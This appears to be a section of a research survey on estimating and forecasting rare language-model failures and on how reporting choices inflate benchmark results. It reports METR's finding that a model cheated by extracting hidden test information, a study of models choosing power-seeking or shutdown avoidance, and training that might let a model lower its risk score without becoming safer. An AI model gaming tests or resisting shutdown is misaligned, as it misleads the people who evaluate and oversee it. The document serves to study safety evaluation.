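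The other savings were much smaller. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with enough failures to study, the median saving was 4.6 times and the second largest was 17 times. These figures are for the most answers per problem and a 10% share of the original distribution. On one template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and the failures were spread out, the method saved nothing.

Kim and colleagues measured these savings on stored answers. They had already run each model on every version of each template, and they simulated both kinds of test by sampling from the results. Because the full results gave them the true rate, they could check that the 99% intervals contained it about 99% of the time. They have not yet shown that the method works on a set of inputs too large to test in full.

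The estimates can distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On a problem about fish attached to a larger animal, gpt-oss-20b had a failure rate of 0.0254% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had a rate of 0.0614%. Both models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed about 2.4 times as often, and the confidence intervals are far apart.

These failure rates are for a majority vote among 16 answers, with ties counted as failures, not for the single answer a user would get. When Kim and colleagues reduced the vote to four answers, Qwen's failure rate on this problem rose to 0.15%. They acknowledge that the method may work less well without voting, because single answers fail in less consistent ways.

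The lowest nonzero failure rate measured was 0.017%, which is 17 times the rate that five nines allows. Nine other combinations of model and template had no majority-vote failures, and a tenth had none once the vote included eight or more answers. The cross-entropy method can't learn from a batch with no failures, so it helps least where failures are rarest, unless the tester has another way to find a first failure.

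### Sampling answers from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and change the answers. For each harmful request, they sample from a deliberately less safe variant of the model and have a judge score the answers. They then weight each harmful answer by

weight = probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the variant

Each of these probabilities is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. The variant produces examples of harmful answers, and the weights make it possible to estimate how often the original model would give them.

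Suppose the original model opens its answer with harmful help once in 10,000 tries and the variant does so half the time. Suppose also that the two continue in the same way afterwards. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 samples from the variant, about 250 will be harmful, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. Real weights vary from answer to answer, and they vary more when the variant differs more from the original, so the least safe variant isn't the best one.

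Importance sampling gave estimates that broadly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. They also tested for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and for inventing facts, using 20 harmless questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for every number of samples they tried, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer failure.

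The comparison is weak for the rarest failures. If a request has a true failure probability of one in 100,000, then 10,000 ordinary samples will usually contain no failures, and Angell and colleagues left requests with no observed failures out of the comparison. When a failure does appear, the ordinary estimate is at least one in 10,000, which is at least ten times the true probability. A correct estimate from importance sampling would then look too low.

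Some of their estimates are too small to confirm by ordinary sampling. For one request about belittling someone because of their gender, they put the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 at five in a trillion. One of 25 innocent rewordings raised the estimate to 0.15%. To check whether rewordings with high estimates were riskier, the team drew 100 ordinary answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 100 requests. The original wordings produced a harmful answer to 11% of the requests, and the wordings with the highest estimates did so for 61%.

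Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe a way to reach rare answers without a separate variant. They cut a complete answer partway through, generate a new ending, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours unusual answers. They repeat this many times, varying how strongly the rule favours unusual answers, to produce samples that range from ordinary to very rare. They then combine the samples with suitable weights. They demonstrated the approach on a small model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read, so it has not yet been shown to work on safety failures.

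### Estimates from a model's internals

Sampling is of little use if nobody can find an input that causes the failure. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, have therefore tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from the numbers inside a model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models with one to four layers. They asked how often random inputs of a given type would make a particular token the model's most probable next token. They ran over four billion random inputs of each type to establish the true rates, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

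One of their methods searches for inputs that produce the token and reweights them. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. It splits the activations from each ordinary input into a part that makes the chosen token more likely and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. Ten thousand inputs yield 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the inputs did.

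Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and searching for inputs did better than using activations. But Wu and Hilton explain why a search can't always work. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles a text into a number, and there is no practical way to work backwards from the number to a text. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the number for its input begins with 40 binary zeros. No realistic search would find such an input, but someone who could see that the model was computing SHA-256 would know that about one random input in a trillion would make it misbehave.

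Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that the input searches often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true rates, which can turn a zero into a more reasonable estimate. A tester who doesn't know the true rates can't make that adjustment, so the earlier ranking may have overrated the searches.

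The method based on activations, by contrast, overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. It treats the two parts of each activation as independent, which they aren't. Parulekar and Liu instead propose multilevel splitting, which divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a large set of simulated activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this with a higher threshold. If one in ten activations passes at each threshold, the estimated probability after seven thresholds is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million.

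The new method was more accurate on average for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the older one for the two-layer model. But it depends on an assumed distribution of activations, and it sometimes produced severe underestimates when that distribution was wrong. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates more heavily, the older method scored better. The heavier penalty makes sense when judging whether a system is safe enough to release, because an underestimate can let a dangerous system through, while an overestimate leads to extra caution.

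The Alignment Research Center has since tried to avoid sampling entirely. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The method starts with a mathematical description of the distribution of inputs, such as their averages and how their parts vary together. It then calculates how each layer changes that description, without running the network on any input.

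Ordinary sampling with N samples gives very little information about probabilities well below 1/N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30% of the true value. If such estimates worked for real models, developers could also use them in training to penalise dangerous outputs that never appeared in the training samples.

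So far the method works only on untrained networks, whose weights are random. Training creates the specific patterns that make a model useful or dangerous, and the calculation doesn't track them. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that matching ordinary sampling on even a trained network with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough. Current language models have billions of parameters.

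### Who can use these methods

Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights to make the variant, and the probability of every token in each answer to reweight the answers in importance sampling. A developer has all of this for its own model, but an outside tester who can only send prompts to a commercial service doesn't. The methods based on activations have the same limitation.

Kim and colleagues' approach needs only the model's answers, so they could use it on Gemini through Google's service. But it also requires a formula for how often each input occurs. They could write one because they made up the templates and chose to treat every version as equally likely. Nobody has such a formula for the questions people actually ask a chatbot, and a tester who guesses it incorrectly will calculate the wrong weights.

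### Failures the sampler doesn't produce

A language model gives nearly every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so a variant can easily meet the support condition and still never produce a certain kind of failure in any test of realistic size. For example, a variant that is more willing to help with crimes may be no more likely to give a wrong dose of medicine. If the original model sometimes gives wrong doses, the tester will probably see none of these failures and report a rate that is too low, as in the chatbot example.

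Testers can partly check a sampler by averaging the weights of all its samples, including the safe ones. The average should be close to 1, and a result far from 1 shows that the sampler is missing a large part of what the original model does. This check won't reveal a small missing part, though, such as a rare kind of failure. Testers can guard against this by using several samplers aimed at different kinds of failure and by drawing some ordinary samples.

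Weights are much less stable for long agent runs, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its turns. Suppose each turn is equally likely to have a weight of 0.5 or 1.5, so the average is 1. After 50 turns the average is still 1, but half of all runs have weights below about 0.001, and a very few have enormous weights. Even with 70,000 runs, the average weight would have a standard error of about 1, as large as the average.

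Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but didn't test it. The formula needs a simulated user, whose replies may differ from those of real people. Multilevel splitting might suit agents better, since a tester could save the runs that came closest to failure and restart several copies of each from that point. The tester would need a way to score how close a run was to failure, and some failures may come without warning signs to score.

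### When false alarms outnumber failures

Suppose a system fails once in a million uses, and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000. In a million ordinary answers, the judge will flag about 101, of which about 100 will be safe. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original system's answers, and that rate is about 100 times the failure rate in this example.

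In a small test, the effect is also erratic. Most of the chatbot's flagged answers had a weight of 0.002, but a single false alarm on one of the other questions would have a weight of 1.998 and raise the estimate from 0.005% to about 0.2%. Correcting for the judge's error rate helps little because the tester would have to know that rate to within a few parts in a million.

People can check the flagged answers instead, starting with those that have the largest weights. Importance sampling makes this easier because it leaves fewer false alarms to read. The chatbot test would flag about 25 answers, all or nearly all of them real failures, whereas an ordinary test of 500,000 questions would flag about 25 real failures and about 50 false alarms. When the checkers sample the answers that passed, they should take more from the questions with large weights, where a missed failure would distort the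 estimate most.

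## How can the risk of wide use be forecast from a small test?

A developer with an estimated failure rate from a test still has to work out what it means for a system with millions of users. This takes only simple arithmetic if the rate is known and the failures are independent, but it is much harder if most of the risk comes from prompts too unusual to appear in the test.

### From a rate to a number of failures

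If a system fails with probability p on each of n uses, the expected number of failures is np. If the uses are also independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million uses with a failure rate of one in a million, the expected number of failures is 1, but the chance of at least one is only about 63%. The average is still 1 because there is a 26% chance of two or more failures.

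The expected number of failures (np) is close to the chance of at least one failure only when np is small. When np is 0.1, the chance is 9.5%. When np is 3, the chance is 95%, and it can never exceed 100%. Angell and colleagues equate the two figures in a footnote about a system that receives a million queries a day. Such a system would produce one harmful output a day on average, as they say, but it would produce none on more than a third of days.

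Correlation between failures doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it can greatly change the chance of seeing any. Suppose 10,000 companies each send a new prompt every day, 100 times each, to a system that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If one prompt in a million fails, the expected number of failures is still one a day. But the chance of any failure on a given day is only about 1%, because a prompt that fails does so all 100 times. A developer who saw no failures in the first month would have learned little, because the chance of a month without failures is 74%.

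Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. If p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, a million uses will still produce one failure on average, but the chance of at least one falls to 43%.

### An illustration from ChatGPT

A small percentage of a large user base can be a lot of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder, a technology news site, applied these percentages to roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

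These percentages from OpenAI describe the condition of users and don't show how many people in crisis got a bad answer from the model. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it detects them can change the figures significantly.

To estimate the number of failures, a developer would also need the failure rate in these conversations. OpenAI reports that its updated model complied with its guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The other 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go badly and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. For ordinary use, it estimates a 65% drop in responses that don't fully comply, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. If 1% of the 1.2 million people got a seriously bad answer, that would be 12,000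 people a week. If 0.1% did, it would be 1,200.

### Extending the tail

Multiplying by the number of uses doesn't help if the test found no failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast risk from such a test. They measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure, and use the closest cases to predict what will happen with many more prompts. The method has five steps:

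1. Draw m prompts and estimate the failure probability p of each one, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Rank the scores and estimate how rare each one is. For the i-th highest, the estimated share of all prompts that score higher is i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of this share on the other.
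5. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, and convert that score back into a probability.

The score stretches both ends of the probability scale. A failure probability of 0.01% has a score of −2.2, 50% has a score of 0.37, and 90% has a score of 2.25. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can't fall outside that range.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a set of random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three kinds of distribution, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a given point shrinks exponentially as that point rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ,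 then in the tail

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Let Q be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(Q) = 1/n, and

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The failure probability at that score is exp(−exp(−Q)). Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q with a minus sign in front of b, but the plus sign follows from their own line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which analyses the method's errors, also uses the plus sign.

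Jones and colleagues support the choice of a Gumbel tail by comparing trying more prompts to training a language model for longer. Both are a kind of search for a better result, and a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as training continues. This makes the assumption plausible, but only tests can show whether it holds for a particular model and set of prompts.

### A worked forecast

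Suppose a tester measures the failure probabilities of 1,000 prompts, and the ten highest scores give a line with a = −5 and b = −15.7. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.5, so

Q = −(11.5 − 15.7)/(−5) = −0.84

This corresponds to a failure probability of about 9.9%. In the test itself, the highest failure probability would have been around 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues forecast three kinds of risk from the line. Worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among the n prompts, here about 9.9%. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 100,000 would fail more than 10% of the time, and one in 41 million would fail more than half the time. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the system gives one answer to each prompt:

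aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The table assumes that the line holds for the riskiest 1% of prompts and that the rest never fail.

| Prompts | Worst-query risk | Expected failures | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 0.17 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 9.9% | 1.7 | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 23% | 17 | Over 99.99% |

An ordinary test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would have a 98% chance of finding no failures. With 100,000 prompts, at least one failure is likely, even though a failure on any single prompt is unlikely.

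The forecast depends heavily on the slope, which comes from only ten points. If the line passed through the same score at one prompt in 300, roughly the middle of those points, but had a slope of −7 instead of −5, the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 prompts would be 4%. With a slope of −3.5, it would be 25%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance and split these into small test sets and larger sets that represented wide use. They forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 requests from tests of 100 to 1,000. They used two of Anthropic's Claude models and the corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

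The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by over three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 requests reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

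For comparison, the team fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −log p is log-normally distributed. These forecasts were wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average, and they underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. A bell curve fitted to every prompt mostly reflects the ordinary ones. The bell curve did even worse at forecasting behaviour frequency, with average errors of more than three orders of magnitude, compared with about 0.8 for the straight line.

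Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. But even a tester who knew the exact probability that one prompt in n exceeds would underestimate the worst of n prompts about 63% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for a one-in-a-million failure. The forecasts were underestimates in only 34% of cases, which suggests that they tended to be too high, the better kind of error for a safety test. Schwarzer and Niekum found that one cause was the ranking rule, which on average treats the highest test scores as less rare than they are.

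To save computation, the team based most of these results on the probability that a model would give one particular harmful sentence, which ignores every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku drew at least 100 answers to each request and checked whether they contained a key word. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the task was easier. Even reusing the highest probability from the test, without forecasting, gave an average error of 0.47.

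Jones and colleagues also forecast how 100,000 sets of instructions, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, would affect a model's choices. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

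The researchers then used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget searching for harmful prompts with a cheaper model or with one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was better more often. When the choice made more than a 100-fold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

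### Does one wording stand for the rest?

Any forecast depends on which prompts the tester uses and exactly how they are worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, producing the set that included the innocent rewordings mentioned earlier. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer. For the riskiest rewording of that request, the estimate was 19%. The estimate for the same request rose from about one in 8 million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from one in 5,000 to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

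Picking the highest of 25 rough estimates exaggerates the change somewhat, but the earlier check with ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern. If one rewording fails 19% of the time, the average failure rate across the original and its 25 rewordings is at least 0.7%. A tester who tried only the original wording of that request would underestimate it several thousandfold.

Angell and colleagues then tried to predict the risk of prompts they had not measured. They randomly divided all 7,725 rewordings into a test set with 30% of them and a deployment set with the rest. Let F(τ) be the share of test prompts with a failure probability of τ or less. For n new prompts, drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that the worst will exceed τ is

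1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 99.9% of test prompts are at or below the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will exceed it. The predictions closely matched the estimates for the deployment set.

This task is much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The deployment set was only a little more than twice the size of the test set, and with a random split, nearly every request would have had rewordings in both. The method also uses the observed shares directly instead of fitting a tail. If no test prompt exceeds the threshold, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however many prompts users send. The experiment therefore supports measuring many wordings of a request, but it doesn't show that a tester can forecast failures from new kinds of requests.

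### When the tail changes shape

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution, but even then the test may miss a rare kind of prompt. Suppose that, in the worked example, one prompt in 10,000 contains a trick that makes the system fail 80% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these. If it includes none, the tester would still forecast a worst-query risk of 9.9% for 100,000 prompts, even though about ten of those prompts would each make the system fail 80% of the time. The expected number of failures would be about 10 instead of 1.7.

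The forecast can also be wrong if the tail curves. It will be too low if high scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, and too high if they become rare faster. Bell curves and many other common distributions don't have exactly straight tails on this scale.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts seriously underestimated the risk on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times lower than the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts.

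The forecasts tended to be too high for Jones and colleagues' machine-written requests and too low for these real ones, so a developer can't correct them with one standard adjustment. An adjustment based on the first experiment would have lowered the second experiment's forecasts, which already tended to be too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until its riskiest prompts follow the line. They tried this in a game where a small model had to keep a password secret. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts.

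Such training needs safeguards, because a model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one run without the usual safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in one set of trained models and found no leaks in the longer answers. They have not tried the method on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

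### Users who adapt

Real users retry and share prompts, so their prompts aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution. In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 prompts fails 9.9% of the time. Someone who sends it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If that person posts the prompt online and 10,000 people each try it once, about 990 of them will get a harmful answer, even though the forecast for 100,000 separate prompts was fewer than two failures in total.

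Jones and colleagues studied only users who don't adapt, and they name attackers who adjust to the model as an open problem. Worst-query risk is the most useful of their three measures for judging this risk, because it shows what an attacker could exploit after finding the right prompt. But it covers only the kinds of prompt in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum examined a simple change in attacks in the password game. When they fitted the line to the mildest attacks and used it to forecast the results of the others, the squared error rose more than fourfold.

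### Testing on real conversations

Developers can reduce the gap between test and use by testing new models on real user requests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this as a preview of how a new model may behave. The research paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), argues that most safety tests are unrepresentative and that models can generally recognise them as tests. The Decoder reports that the simulation used anonymised user conversations and correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. Predicting whether a kind of error will become more or less common is easier than predicting how often it will occur.

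Even with realistic prompts, a test can miss rare failures if the sample is too small. If a developer replays 100,000 independent conversations and finds no failures, then by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 failures in a billion conversations. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) likewise say that OpenAI's simulation loses precision when failures are rare enough.

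Eshra and colleagues' own method estimates the rates of rarer events by applying a form of multilevel splitting to artificial prompts drawn from a known distribution. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and they say the estimates are suitable for comparing models under the same conditions, not for predicting how often the behaviour will occur in use.

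Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. A developer would track the highest failure probability among the prompts users send and estimate how much longer the system could run before the risk became too high. The developer could also use new prompts to check whether the tail still followed the line, and refit the line as people changed how they used the system.

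## How do choices in reporting make results look better than they are?

Developers can run a sound test on realistic prompts and still publish a misleading figure, because they usually have several results to choose from. They may have tested different versions of the system, scored the same answers in more than one way, or changed the software around the model. Each result can be accurate, but the most favourable one will tend to make the system look safer than it is in use.

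### The best of ten equal versions

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, and each would answer 80% of a certain kind of question correctly. She tests each version on its own random sample of 200 questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points

The ten scores will scatter around 80%. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve exceeds the true value by 1.54 standard errors on average. If the developer publishes only the best score, she will report about 84%, even though no version is better than 80%.

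| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 84.4% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 86.4% |

Error bars don't correct for reporting only the best score, because the usual formula assumes that nobody picked the score for being high. A 95% interval lies entirely above the true value about 2.5% of the time for a single score, but about 22% of the time for the best of ten.

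Reporting only the best of several versions also makes failure rates look lower than they are. If ten versions each fail 1% of the time and the developer draws 1,000 answers from each, the version with the fewest failures will have about 5.5 on average, for a reported rate of 0.55%. Selection also makes a result with no failures more likely. A version that fails 0.3% of the time has only a 5% chance of having no failures in 1,000 trials, but among ten such versions there is a 40% chance that at least one will have none. Applying the rule of three to that version alone would then give a bound that the evidence doesn't justify.

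The simplest remedy is to test the chosen version again on new questions and publish the second result, which will be 80% on average.

### Seeds, prompts and checkpoints

Developers usually choose among random seeds (the numbers that start the software's random draws), wordings of the instructions, or checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training). They usually test all of these on the same questions, so the scores tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the average excess shrinks to 1.54 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the developer in the example would gain about 3.1 points from choosing the best of ten, instead of 4.4.

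The gain from reporting the best seed depends on how much the system's results vary between runs. Agent X, which has an 80% chance of solving each task, would gain the full 4.4 points from the best of ten runs on 200 tasks, while Agent Y would gain nothing because it solves the same 80% of tasks every time.

Some of the gain can be real if the versions differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of the ten versions have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best observed score will then average 85.3%, but the version that earned it will have an average true score of 81.8%. On average, only a third of the apparent improvement will appear in a second test. The developer keeps the real gain only if she releases the version she tested, with the same instructions.

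### Private submissions to Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about this effect concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52%.

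Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the version they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

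The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they ran an experiment, submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores didn't show a difference in performance. This is true, but the same random variation lets a company raise its published score by choosing the better result. The margins of about 21 points either way imply a standard error of about 11 for each score, so two copies of one model will differ by about 12 points on average. A company that publishes the higher score therefore gains about 6 points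 on average from chance alone.

The size of the effect is harder to settle. In their summary, Singh and colleagues say that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but elsewhere they give about 50 points for 20 versions. The first figure requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second requires only 27. Arena objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each.

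Arena's figure is about the right size if all 50 versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 would gain about 14 points by chance. Larger gains require versions that differ in quality, and Arena considers those gains legitimate because the site is helping companies find the model that users like best. Arena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes come in. If the old votes still count, the bias fades gradually and is half its original size once there are as many new votes as old.

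Arena says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that any company can submit as many versions as the site has room for. If a company tested more than ten versions at once, Arena plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. Singh and colleagues want companies to publish every score, including those of versions they abandon. In its first, shorter reply, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this doesn't answer the objection that the company may have chosen that model for its score.

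### One attempt, several attempts or a vote

Developers can also change a result without testing more versions, by changing what counts as a success. Suppose a model attempts every question on a test five times, and on each attempt it has a 60% chance of answering correctly in one half of the test and a 30% chance in the other half.

| What counts as a success | First half | Second half | Whole test |
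|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| At least one of five | 99% | 83% | 91% |
| A majority of five | 68% | 16% | 42% |
| All five | 8% | 0.2% | 4% |

All these figures describe the same model. Voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on the others, so it can raise or lower the total.

Scoring a safety test by majority vote over several answers to each prompt can hide most of the failures. If a prompt has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least three of five answers are harmful is only 0.9%. The vote is a fair measure of a product that generates five answers and shows the user the most common kind. An ordinary chatbot shows the first answer it generates, so the right figure for it is 10%.

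At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. Willison notes that this is the share of problems the model solved within four attempts. Assuming the attempts were independent, the average success rate for one attempt could be anywhere from about 70% (if all the problems were equally hard) to 99.2% (if the model always solved some and never solved the rest). A reader who compares the reported score with another model's single-attempt score could therefore see a gap of up to 29 points between models that perform equally well.

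### Three time horizons for one model

Testers sometimes have to decide whether an apparent success should count. When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

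| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest. A time horizon comes from a curve fitted to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, so the few longest tasks influence it heavily. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all data for several of those tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

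None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate the model's abilities. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement, and it concluded from other evidence that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of rival models.

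Which estimate looks better depends on the reader. A customer may be impressed by a horizon of 270 hours, while someone assessing the model's danger would find 11.3 hours more reassuring. METR published all three estimates. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Two set-ups for the same games

The software that connects a model to a test is called a harness. It controls what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI tests, shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, and the score reflects how few actions a model needs compared with people.

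ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories instead of dropping them. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
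|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six scores and come from different settings. This selection matters little here because the gap between the harnesses is more than 35 points at every setting.

OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. That comparison made Astra's score look about thirteen times as high as Sol's. When both models used the Standard harness, it was about eight times as high.

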